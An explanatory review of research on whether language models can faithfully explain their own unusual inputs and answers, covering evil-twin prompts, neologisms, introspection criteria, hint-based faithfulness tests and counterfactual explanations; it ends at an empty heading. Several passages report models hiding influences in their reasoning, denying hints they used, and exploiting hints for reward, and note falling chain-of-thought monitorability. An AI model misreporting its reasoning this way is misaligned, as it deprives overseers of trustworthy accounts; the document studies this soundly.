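# Can Language Models Explain Their Own Unusual Inputs? The Evidence from Self-Reports

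## What it means for a model to explain its input correctly

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It learns to predict what comes next by training on a very large body of writing, and further training teaches it to answer questions, as products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do. Users and researchers often ask these systems why they gave some answer or how an instruction affected them. A *self-report* is a model's reply to any question about its own input, behaviour or internal processing.

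Most checks of self-reports use ordinary questions. A smaller body of work uses inputs that look like nonsense to people but still change a model's behaviour in regular ways. Anyone who reads English can paraphrase an ordinary prompt, so a correct paraphrase is little evidence of self-knowledge. A string of word fragments, or a vector that matches no word, is a good test case because it leaves much less to paraphrase.

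### From text to probabilities

Software first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model replaces each token with its *embedding*, a long list of numbers (a vector) learned in training. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors one layer at a time. The intermediate numbers are the model's *activations*, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls "representations".

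The model finishes its computation by assigning a probability to every token in the vocabulary. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that should end in "Berlin", where the model should give "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" a smaller one still. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens at each step gives the probability of the whole answer, so each prompt determines an *output distribution* over all the answers the model might give.

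Odd inputs enter this chain at different points. An *optimized prompt* is a string of real tokens that an automatic search chose to produce some behaviour, and people usually can't read it. A *soft prompt* bypasses the vocabulary by putting a sequence of trained vectors where token embeddings would go. A *neologism* is a new word whose embedding researchers train to produce a behaviour while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. *Glitch tokens* arise by accident. They are vocabulary entries that rarely appeared in training and that the model handles erratically. Researchers can also intervene later in the chain, by writing the opening words of the model's answer (a *prefill*) or by adding a concept's vector to the activations and asking whether the model detects it (*concept injection*).

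### Three requests that sound like one

"Explain this input" can ask what the input means, what it makes the model do, or how it does so. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for garbled strings that work like ordinary instructions. One optimized prompt, "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", was derived from the instruction "Name two ways to aerate soil." A good answer to the first question would be that the string asks for two ways to aerate soil. A good answer to the second would be that the model will give a short reply with two methods in it. The third question is much harder, because answering it requires identifying the parts of the string that matter and the internal steps through which they act. A patient human could answer the first question because "aerate soil" is visible in the string, and still have no idea what "waysierno"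 contributes. It may well contribute something, because random token replacements did more damage to the garbled prompts than to the natural ones.

A model's explanation of an input can be wrong as a definition and still help reproduce the input's effect. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a new word to make Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, answer in one sentence. They then asked the model for synonyms of the word. One was "lack", which is an incorrect definition, but asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8.

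A model can also fail in the opposite way, by reliably doing something it can't describe. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained an open 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to make choices for 100 fictitious characters. Each character had preferences that the training data never stated, such as how much weight Gregor Samsa gives a washing machine's noise relative to its price. The model learned to apply these preferences well before it could describe them accurately. Early in training, the preferences recovered from its choices correlated 0.82 with the intended ones, but the preferences it reported when asked correlated only about 0.25 with those it was using. Later in training the two figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

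*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) makes a similar separation in its scoring. It studies number sequences that covertly pass on a preference for an animal, and tries to recover a written prompt with the same effect. One score measures whether the recovered prompt names the animal, and another measures whether the prompt makes a model prefer that animal.

As for the third request, Lindsey (2026) notes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that models can get a calculation right and misdescribe how they did it. Explaining "how" can mean answering several different questions. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what their internal features encode, how their activations affect one another, and how much particular input tokens influence the output.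 The last of these bears most directly on a garbled prompt.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces a human reader, and *faithful* if it identifies what drove the model's behaviour. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) sets out this distinction, which is standard in the field, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case because people will act on it.

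A model's explanation can sound reasonable and still be wrong. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. That principle is respectable, but it can't have determined the choice, because the model swerved when the sexes were swapped. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, found with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that how plausible people found an explanation did not correlate with how well it predicted the model's other answers.

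Nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so every test of it relies on a proxy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these proxies rest on different assumptions and can disagree across tasks and models. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests do not suit self-explanations, because the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, and the request for an explanation may itself alter the decision. Both problems are real, but they weaken conclusions from a single run more than they weaken the case for testing.

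The meaning of "faithful" also varies between papers. Atkinson and colleagues call a report faithful when it matches the model's behaviour, so a lucky guess counts. They use "grounding" for the further requirement that the process described caused the report.

### The plug-in test, and what it leaves open

The most direct check for odd inputs is the *plug-in test*, which Hewitt and colleagues proposed for neologisms. Researchers replace the odd input with the model's own description of it (its *verbalization*) and measure how much of the input's effect remains.

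In an invented example, a model's answers to a set of questions average 40 sentences, and adding an odd prompt cuts the average to 2. A researcher asks the model to describe the odd prompt, and it replies that the prompt calls for short answers without background. When the researcher replaces the odd prompt with that description, the answers average 10 sentences. The odd prompt shortens the average answer by 38 sentences and the description shortens it by 30, so the description reproduces 30/38, or 79%, of the effect.

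That description is useful to someone who wants short answers, or who wants to know roughly what the odd prompt was for. But the model could have produced it without introspecting. If it had already given a few two-sentence answers in the conversation, it could have read them and inferred that the prompt asks for brevity. If the odd prompt contained a fragment such as "brf", the model could have guessed from that, as a person might. It might also tend to describe any strange string as a request for brevity, in which case its good score would be a coincidence. Asking it about a few strings that do something else would reveal this.

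The first of these routes may have affected one experiment. Hewitt and colleagues trained a neologism to make Gemma overuse the word "like", had Gemma answer a questionnaire about the neologism, and gave the replies to a stronger model to summarize. They suspect that the summary was based on how often "like" appeared in the replies, rather than on what Gemma wrote about the neologism.

A low score is also ambiguous, because it depends on both how accurate the description is and how well the model follows it. For example, "Answer in two sentences" would describe the invented prompt exactly, but a model that follows length instructions badly might still write ten sentences.

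### Measuring the whole effect

Sentence counts are crude. If the invented prompt also switched every answer into French, a count would never show it. *KL divergence* compares the complete output distributions of two prompts. For distributions P and Q it is the average, over answers x drawn from P, of

log P(x) − log Q(x).

The result is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and it generally changes if P and Q swap places. Melamed and colleagues estimate it by sampling answers to the original prompt, computing each answer's probability under both the original and the substitute prompt, and averaging the difference between the log probabilities.

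On the soil instruction, their garbled string scored 3.7. They also showed GPT-4 the sampled answers and asked for a prompt that might have produced them. Its suggestion, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", scored 19.4. If the logarithms are natural, an answer to the original instruction is on (geometric) average about 40 times less probable under the garbled string than under the instruction itself, and about 270 million times less probable under GPT-4's prompt. These figures cover entire answers, so small differences at each token add up. GPT-4 got the topic right but left out the "two ways", an omission that most readers would forgive but KL divergence penalizes. The measure is therefore good for deciding whether two prompts do the same thing, but harsh as a test of whether a description is roughly correct.

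### Altered inputs and outside models

Another approach asks whether the explanation helps someone predict the model. If a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, it ought to answer "yes" about penguins as well; the example comes from Chen and colleagues. Mayne and colleagues have a second model predict the first model's answer to a slightly altered question, once without the explanation and once with it. Their score is the gain in accuracy divided by the largest gain possible:

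(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

An explanation that raises a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80% closes a third of the gap to perfect accuracy, while one that misleads the predictor gets a negative score. The choice of altered questions matters a great deal. Mayne and colleagues take theirs from real datasets because random edits tend to produce incoherent questions. This approach is hard to apply to garbled prompts, which have no naturally occurring variants to sample. One can delete a fragment and ask what will change, but it's less clear which deletions make a fair test.

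Neither prediction nor the plug-in test shows where an explanation came from. To find out, researchers test for *privileged access*, which is knowledge a model has of itself that an equally informed outside observer lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates this with hunger, which the hungry person knows about in a way that onlookers don't. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict properties of its own answers, such as whether a number it would give is even, and trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If the first model still predicts itself better on new tasks, the shared facts alone can't explain the advantage. With Llama 3.1 70B as the first model and GPT-4o as the second, the advantage was 17 percentage points, though the method failed on more complex tasks.

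Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Their example of a report that fails this test is a patient who wakes up, reads a thermometer and correctly announces a fever. The fever caused the announcement, but anyone in the room could have made it. They tested whether four GPT-4 and Gemini models could report their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. When asked to write a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always reported a high temperature, whatever the setting was, and they judged their own temperature no better than other models did.

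The outsider can also be a simple classifier. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which models had seemed to predict labels derived from their own activations, and found that simple classifiers given only the input embeddings did as well or better. In the invented example, one could run a similar check by showing another model the odd prompt and a few of the two-sentence answers. If that model's description also recovers 79% of the effect, the first model's self-report is not evidence that it has special knowledge.

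### Lindsey's four criteria for introspection

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, sets four conditions that a model's description of its internal state must meet to demonstrate what he calls introspective awareness.

*Accuracy* means that the description is true. A model that claims knowledge it doesn't have fails here.

*Grounding* means the description depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have produced a different description. A model may call itself "a transformer-based language model" only because training taught it the phrase, in which case the description is correct but not grounded. To test grounding for the invented prompt, one could build a second odd string that lengthens answers and see whether the description changes to match.

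*Internality* means that the causal path to the model's description stays inside the model and does not run through text it has already written. Suppose a researcher steers a model to obsess over some subject, and after a few sentences the model remarks on the obsession. It may have noticed the obsession by reading its own sentences. Asking for the description before the model has answered anything largely prevents this. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) goes further in its own task and scores only the first token of the reply, before the model has any words of its own to read.

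*Metacognitive representation*, the hardest of the four criteria to define, requires a model to represent its own state internally as a state. Lindsey imagines stimulating a model so that it tends to produce the word "love", then asking what it is thinking about. The model begins with the usual "I am thinking about", and the impulse makes it add "love". The sentence is correct, but the model registered nothing about its own state before producing the word. To meet the criterion, it would have needed an internal representation of something like "a thought about love". Lindsey does not claim to have shown such a representation directly. He tests for it indirectly by asking whether the model notices any unexpected thought, because an impulse towards "love" does not by itself produce a "yes".

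Singh and colleagues doubt that correct answers can ever show whether a model meets the fourth criterion. A trivial rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grow past some size would detect tampering reliably without monitoring anything in the relevant sense. They want evidence, drawn from the model's internal organization, that a separate process represents its other states. Zou and colleagues, who adopt Lindsey's criteria, reply that noticing an internal anomaly does count as introspective access, provided that the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change into an answer. The dispute is partly about how much the word "introspection" should require. Someone who only wants to know what a garbled prompt does can leave it unresolved. For that purpose, accuracy matters most, and grounding matters because it gives a reason to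 expect the next description to be accurate too.

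## How reliable explanations of ordinary prompts are

Psychologists were testing people's explanations of their own choices decades before anyone could ask a language model for one. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe showing 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings, in what was presented as a consumer survey, and asking which was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected them when interviewers asked.

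In another of their experiments, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. The experimenters expected the pair to make "Tide" more likely. Across eight cues of this kind, students gave the expected word 20% of the time if they had learned the cue and 10% if they hadn't. Nearly all the students still remembered the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide is the best-known detergent, or that their mother uses it. When asked directly, about a third agreed that the word pairs had probably had an effect, but these reports did not match the cues' actual effects. For some of the words, nobody reported an influence, and for one word, more than twice as many students reported an influence as the cue had probably affected.

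Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own responses by applying a general theory of what causes what, without observing their own thinking. Their explanations are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and otherwise wrong but equally plausible. An experiment with a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* supports this conclusion. Some students read the passage with a description of a baby's messy crib, and others read it without. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that students reported, yet 86% of those who had read it said that it had increased the impact. Students who saw the description only afterwards predicted almost exactly the effects that the others had reported, so reading it as part of the passage gave students no better information about its effect than guessing.

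The experiments have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would matter were no better than their subjects' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the position effect to avoid looking foolish. A cue that raises a word's frequency from 10% to 20% also leaves much room for other causes, so a student whose mother did use Tide may have named the more important cause. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the article's legacy "mixed" because it was perhaps the most cited work in recent consciousness studies, but no experimental programme was continuing it.

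Language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing about why people do things, and they can draw on it to explain their own answers. On ordinary prompts, these explanations will often be right. This makes it hard to tell whether a correct explanation is based on what actually produced the answer or is just a good guess.

### Planted biases and hints

One way to separate the two is to repeat the stockings experiment on a model. Researchers plant a bias towards one answer in a readable prompt, then check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues did this with difficult reasoning tasks in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Their models wrote a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps before the final answer. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the planted biases included a positional pattern in the example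 answers and a suggested answer attributed to an authority figure. The biases systematically influenced the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

Chen, Benton and colleagues used the method in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) to test reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. The researchers planted six types of hint in multiple-choice questions. The score covers only cases in which the hint changed the answer, so a model is not penalized for leaving out a hint it ignored. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers improved these rates modestly before the gains levelled off. Where such training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. *Can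 We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while using the hint.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Models acknowledged the hint at rates from 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), and a model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. When the hint played on the models' tendency to agree with a suggested answer, they acknowledged it 53.9% of the time. The low rates for Claude and DeepSeek-R1 therefore don't hold for reasoning models in general, though no model in the set acknowledged every hint.

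A keyword search found acknowledgements of the influence in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the answers shown to the user. Young takes this to mean that models recognize the influence and then suppress the acknowledgement. The gap may instead arise because a final answer is usually a short summary that leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who reads only the answer will miss most of the acknowledgements.

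*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. A model may follow the hint and also work through an argument that contributes to its choice. Its explanation is then incomplete, but the reasons it gives are still real. The omission is serious if the hint decided the answer, and in these experiments it did, at least in the sense that the answer would have been different without it.

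These tests are also becoming less useful on the strongest models. They work only when a model falls for the bait, and Mayne and colleagues argue that capable models now do so less often, which leaves too few cases to score. They cite documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which Anthropic acknowledges that it lacked "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its model card for GPT-6 Astra a "substantial decrease" in how well overseers can monitor the model's chain of thought compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

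### A sum done one way and described another

Experimenters who plant a hint know one cause of the model's answer. Researchers can also look for causes inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, carried out a range of tasks, including adding two numbers. When asked how it got its result, Claude described the method children learn at school, saying it had "added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1" and gone on from there (quoted in *Sabrina Hossenfelder looks at Claude 3.5 Haiku*, 2025).

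But the tracing showed that the model did not follow a standard algorithm for addition, as a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* notes, and that it used lookup tables, which store results so they don't have to be worked out. Hossenfelder, a physicist, describes the process as a heuristic approximation. Claude's reply described a valid way to add, but not the way Claude had just done it. Nisbett and Wilson's theory fits the case well, because carrying the one is a common explanation in human writing and the obvious one to give for a sum.

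This evidence comes from one small model and one kind of task, so it shows that such errors happen but not how often. It also shows a limit of any test that judges an explanation by how well it predicts the model's answers. Someone who believed Claude's explanation and used the schoolbook method to predict its answer to the next sum would normally be right, so the false explanation would score well.

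### Predicting a model from its explanation

For many purposes, people want to predict what a model will do. A doctor who uses one to assess patients, for example, may care much more about how it will assess the next patient than about its circuits. Mayne and colleagues designed their 2026 study around this kind of prediction. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, including some of the strongest available at the time.

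In the heart-disease part of the study, for example, a model reads a short description of a patient, such as a man in his forties with normal cholesterol and a certain type of chest pain. It decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains its decision, giving either the answer or the explanation first, at random. The altered question describes a second patient who differs from the first in at most two features. Another model, the predictor, tries to predict the first model's decision about the second patient, both with and without seeing the explanation.

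The researchers did this for 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets, which also covered diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, income, employees leaving their jobs, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. They averaged the results over five predictors. Their score, the *normalized simulatability gain*, is the share of the gap to perfect accuracy that the explanations close.

Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the normalized gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. If the two highest figures belong to the same model, its predictors were right about 70% of the time without explanations and about 81% of the time with them. The result held with different predictors, with different prompt wordings, and with chains of thought in place of the explanations written for users.

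Within the Qwen 3 family, every larger model explained itself better than the next smaller one, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend with size. The subject mattered more than model size. Averaged over all the models, the gain was 42.8% on the diabetes data and only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas.

A model that answers the same question differently on different occasions can't score 100%, even if its explanations are honest. To measure how much this lowers scores, Mayne and colleagues sampled many answers from two models and calculated the score of a hypothetical predictor that always picked the model's most likely answer. This maximum was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, which actually scored 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, which scored 34.9%. Randomness therefore explains part of the shortfall, but both models scored less than half of their maximum.

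#### Explanations that mislead

The gain is a net figure. If predictors get 300 of 1,000 answers wrong without the explanations and 200 wrong with them, the explanations may have corrected 100 mistakes and caused none, or corrected 150 and caused 50. The second case is worse for anyone relying on a particular explanation, though the gain is the same.

Mayne and colleagues therefore separately counted the explanations that led all five predictors to the wrong answer, which they call "egregiously misleading" in the conference abstract. These made up 5–15% of all explanations, depending on the model. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. One example is GPT-5.2's principle of not taking active measures, which it abandoned when the pedestrians' sexes were swapped.

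Most of the evidence suggests that such explanations do not cover up prejudice. In the income task, changing a person's education or occupation made an egregiously misleading explanation more likely, while changing sex, race or age made almost no difference. In the breast cancer task, the risk rose most, by a factor of 1.83, when the second patient differed in whether she had received radiation therapy. Tumour severity had the most influence on the models' decisions but hardly affected the risk. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have trouble putting some of their criteria into words. That seems a fair reading for these tasks, since none of them gave a model much reason to hide anything.

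#### Self-explanations against those of other models

An explanation might help a predictor only by supplying relevant facts about heart disease, in which case another model's explanation would help just as much. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. They used the three best models of each family, and only predictors from outside the families involved. The table gives the normalized gain with each kind of explanation.

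| Model family | Model's own explanation | Another model's explanation | Advantage in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Models' own explanations did better than other models' explanations in every family, even when the other models were stronger, and the differences are too large to be explained by chance. Part of the advantage could come from a model rereading its own chain of thought, but the Gemma 3 models don't write one and still had an advantage, though the smallest. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access.

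But the other models' explanations delivered between 88% and 95% of the benefit. Most of what makes a self-explanation useful is available to an outsider who knows the question and the answer, much as it was to the students who had not read about the crib. The remaining advantage is real, but it could have more than one cause. A model that made up its reasons might show the same advantage, because the same training shaped both its answers and its idea of a good reason. Its invented reasons would then fit its later decisions better than another model's would. The experiment can't rule this out, since it only compares models from different families. Comparing a model with a nearly identical one would be a harder test.

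The study has other limits. Its main tasks were all yes-or-no decisions about people described by a few features, and extending the measure to free text remains an open problem. Its predictors were other language models rather than people. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar two-stage test with both human users and model judges, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

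### Where a model's answer would change

Models' explanations look much less reliable when models are asked what change to the input would have changed their answer. Suppose a model has said that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease, and a doctor asks what would have to be different for the model to say "low risk". The model might reply that a blood pressure of 110 would have been enough. Anyone can check this *counterfactual explanation* by giving the model the altered patient's details in a new conversation.

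Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether the change proposed in a counterfactual explanation flips the model's answer, and whether it is no bigger than necessary. Measuring this second property requires knowing exactly where the answer flips, so they built three small datasets containing every combination of a few features. The income dataset, for example, combines 80 ages with 24 levels of education to make 1,920 imaginary people. Each of seven models made a prediction for every entry, then gave a counterfactual explanation for each prediction.

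When the researchers asked for a change that would flip the answer, the models nearly always supplied one that worked, but it was usually far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but its changes overshot the nearest sufficient one by 16% of the dataset's full span for income, 42% for house prices and 50% for heart disease. When asked what would make it value a house at more than $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. That answer is correct, but the user learns almost nothing from it about where the model's valuation crosses $1.5 million.

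The researchers then asked for the smallest change that would flip the answer. The models erred in the other direction, proposing edits that were too small to do so. On the income data, the average share of explanations that flipped the answer fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and datasets, only 14.9% of explanations gave exactly the smallest sufficient change, and no model reached 32% on any dataset.

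Mayne, Kearns and colleagues checked two uninteresting reasons the models might have failed. To see whether models could judge which change is smaller, they ran a separate test in which o3 picked the closest of four alternatives correctly in all 1,000 trials. To see whether the point where the answer flips was unstable, they reworded the original question 50 ways. With Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of the explanations that had failed still failed under all 50 rewordings.

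In 30 chains of thought, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 compared candidate changes carefully but never tried to predict its own answers, reasoning as though some other system would be answering. Explicit instructions to predict its own answers barely helped, raising the share of successful explanations from 21.4% to 23.3%. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues suggest that ordinary training doesn't reward a model for predicting how it would behave in a separate conversation. Some researchers have since trained models to do this.

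Harry Mayne is the first author of both this study and the more positive one, and their findings are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. An explanation that mentions high blood pressure and age can help a predictor judge which answer the model is more likely to give for the next patient, even if the model can't correctly state whether its answer changes at a blood pressure of 130 or 118. The newer study also used newer models, so some of the difference may be due to progress, though the older study found no link between a model's general ability and its success at the task. On this evidence, a model's explanation of an ordinary prompt shows fairly well which factors it takes into account, but is a poor guide to the exact values at which its answer changes.

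### Measures of faithfulness that disagree

The results so far come from different tests, and a model that does well on one may do badly on another. If all the tests measured the same underlying quality, training a model to do better on one should improve its scores on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with six measures of whether a chain of thought is faithful, in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*.

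In four of the measures, researchers alter the written reasoning by cutting it off early, inserting a mistake, replacing it with meaningless filler, or paraphrasing it. If the model relies on its reasoning, the first three should change its answer, but paraphrasing should not. The fifth measure checks whether the reasoning and the answer depend on the same words in the question. The sixth makes the model unlearn the knowledge used in one step of the reasoning. If the answer then changes, the model is taken to have relied on that step.

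Sun and colleagues had three small open models (Gemma 3 4B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) write several chains of thought for each question in a science quiz and a logic quiz. They used one of six faithfulness measures to pick the most and least faithful chains, trained the model to prefer the most faithful ones, and scored it on all six measures. Among the four tampering measures, training on one improved another in 45 of 72 comparisons on the science questions and 51 of 72 on the logic questions. If the measures had nothing in common, about half the comparisons would show an improvement by chance, so the measures share something, but not very much.

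*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Jingyi Sun's doctoral thesis, includes this work as a chapter and says in its summary that such gains "do not usually transfer". Going by the counts, they usually did, so the paper's own wording, that they do not "consistently" transfer, is more accurate. Unreliable transfer is still enough to support the thesis's conclusion that a single measure can mislead.

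Some of the disagreement comes from how the tests are built. A model scores well on the inserted-mistakes test if it reacts to changes in its reasoning, and on the paraphrase test if it doesn't react when only the wording changes. Training a model to react to inserted mistakes lowered its paraphrase score in 8 of 12 cases. Training on the unlearning measure carried over better, improving scores on the other measures in 47 of 55 comparisons. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend it as the safer training target, but they say they have not verified that any of the six measures is valid.

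A higher score doesn't necessarily mean better self-knowledge. Before training, Qwen2.5 chose "a spa trip" as a good way to improve one's health, then argued that the benefits of a spa might not amount to better health. After training, it made the same choice and supported it with a fact given in the question, that rest is good for health. The new explanation is better for the reader because it agrees with the answer, but it may not be a more accurate account of why the model chose the spa.

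The same test can give different results depending on how it is scored. Young reports that three methods of deciding whether a chain of thought acknowledges a hint, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that played on agreeableness, agreement between methods was at worst barely above chance. The difference between 25% and 39% in the hint experiments is about the size of that 12.9-point spread, so small gaps between models scored in different studies mean little. The plug-in test for odd inputs avoids this problem because it measures what the model does with a description, so nobody has to interpret the description.

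## Garbled prompts that still steer a model

A plug-in test measures how much of an odd input's effect a description reproduces. Judging whether the description is accurate also requires knowing what the input does and which parts of it cause the effect. Researchers have learned much of this for optimized prompts, which are strings of real tokens produced by automatic searches.

A correct explanation of a garbled prompt must get the details of the request right, not just the topic. If it says a particular fragment matters, removing that fragment should change the model's answers. Some fragments have almost no effect, so a model that gives every fragment a meaning is making some of those meanings up.

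### The search for evil twins

Melamed and colleagues called their garbled strings "evil twins" because the strings act like ordinary instructions but people can't read them. To find one, they had a model write 100 answers to an instruction, then searched for another prompt that made the same answers as probable as possible. For answers d₁ to dₙ, the search looks for the prompt p with the highest value of

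log P(d₁ | p) + log P(d₂ | p) + … + log P(dₙ | p).

The original instruction doesn't appear in this sum. Raising the sum still lowers the estimated KL divergence from the instruction, because the part of the divergence that depends on the instruction is the same for every p.

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ prompts of ten tokens, too many to test, so the program changes one token at a time. It uses the model's gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would affect the score, to shortlist replacements, then tests some of them and keeps the best. Nothing in the basic search favors real words, so the garbled results are not very surprising. When Melamed and colleagues added a penalty for unnatural text, the prompts became easier to read but matched the originals less well. The search without the penalty came closer to the original about 70% of the time.

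Melamed and colleagues compared the prompts found by the search with prompts that GPT-4 guessed from the same answers, using 100 instructions for Vicuna 7B, a small open chat model. For "Describe the star formation process", GPT-4 guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a KL divergence of 16.3. The garbled prompt, which includes the fragments "Produ" and "of stars efect", scored 4.4. In the five examples the paper features, the garbled prompts score between 1.6 and 4.4, and GPT-4's score between 12.9 and 19.4.

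Over all 100 instructions, the result depended on where the search began. When it began with arbitrary tokens, the final prompt beat GPT-4's only 54% of the time, which is roughly a tie. When it began with GPT-4's suggestion, the final prompt beat that suggestion about 92% of the time, but a search that tries to improve on its starting prompt should usually end up ahead.

None of this tests self-explanation. GPT-4 never saw the garbled strings. It read another model's answers and guessed what someone might have typed, so its scores show how hard it is to recover a prompt from its outputs alone. Those scores are still a useful baseline. If a model's explanation of an evil twin matches no better than GPT-4's guess, an outsider could have got everything in it from the answers.

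Melamed and colleagues also gave 100 of Vicuna's evil twins to other models and had GPT-4 rate how well each response answered the original instruction. Google's Gemini Pro got the top rating on 75 of them, GPT-4 itself on 62 and Claude 3 Haiku on 36. These models had no part in the search, so the strings can't depend entirely on quirks of Vicuna. But the search for this set began from GPT-4's readable suggestions, and some of what transferred may be ordinary words that survived the search and that a person could also read.

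### Readable clues in gibberish

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, searched for 20-token prompts that would make a chat model write a specific sentence. They called these prompts "LM Babel". For Vicuna 7B, they found working prompts for 66% of the opening sentences from Wikipedia and 35% of those from corporate emails. For Llama 2 7B, they found them for 40% and 20%.

One garbled prompt made Llama 2 write that Hennepin Avenue is a major street in Minneapolis. Most of the prompt is nonsense, but it contains "wiki", "Road" and "Minnesota", so a person could guess that the model would write an encyclopedia entry about a road in Minnesota, though probably not which road. Such clues are common. On average, a prompt shares about two tokens with its target sentence, and prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contain "wiki" or "Wikipedia" even though the sentences never do. A model's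 explanation that "this seems to be asking for a Wikipedia article" may therefore be correct because of clues that a person could also read.

But the clues alone don't make the prompts work. Removing or replacing a single token broke over 70% of the successful prompts, and removing the punctuation broke 97%. Fully explaining the Hennepin prompt would require saying why its brackets and exclamation marks matter, and it's not clear that anyone could do this in plain English.

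Cherepanova and Zou also compared the garbled prompts with a plain request, "Repeat this sentence:", followed by the target. For the Wikipedia sentences, Llama 2 7B gave each token of the target a geometric average probability of about 55% after a garbled prompt and about 15% after the plain request. For Vicuna 7B, the figures were about 77% and 91%. "It makes me write this exact sentence" would be a perfect description of what a garbled prompt does, but it would do badly on the plug-in test with Llama 2, because the target is less likely after the plain request than after the gibberish.

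### Padding, keywords and the last token

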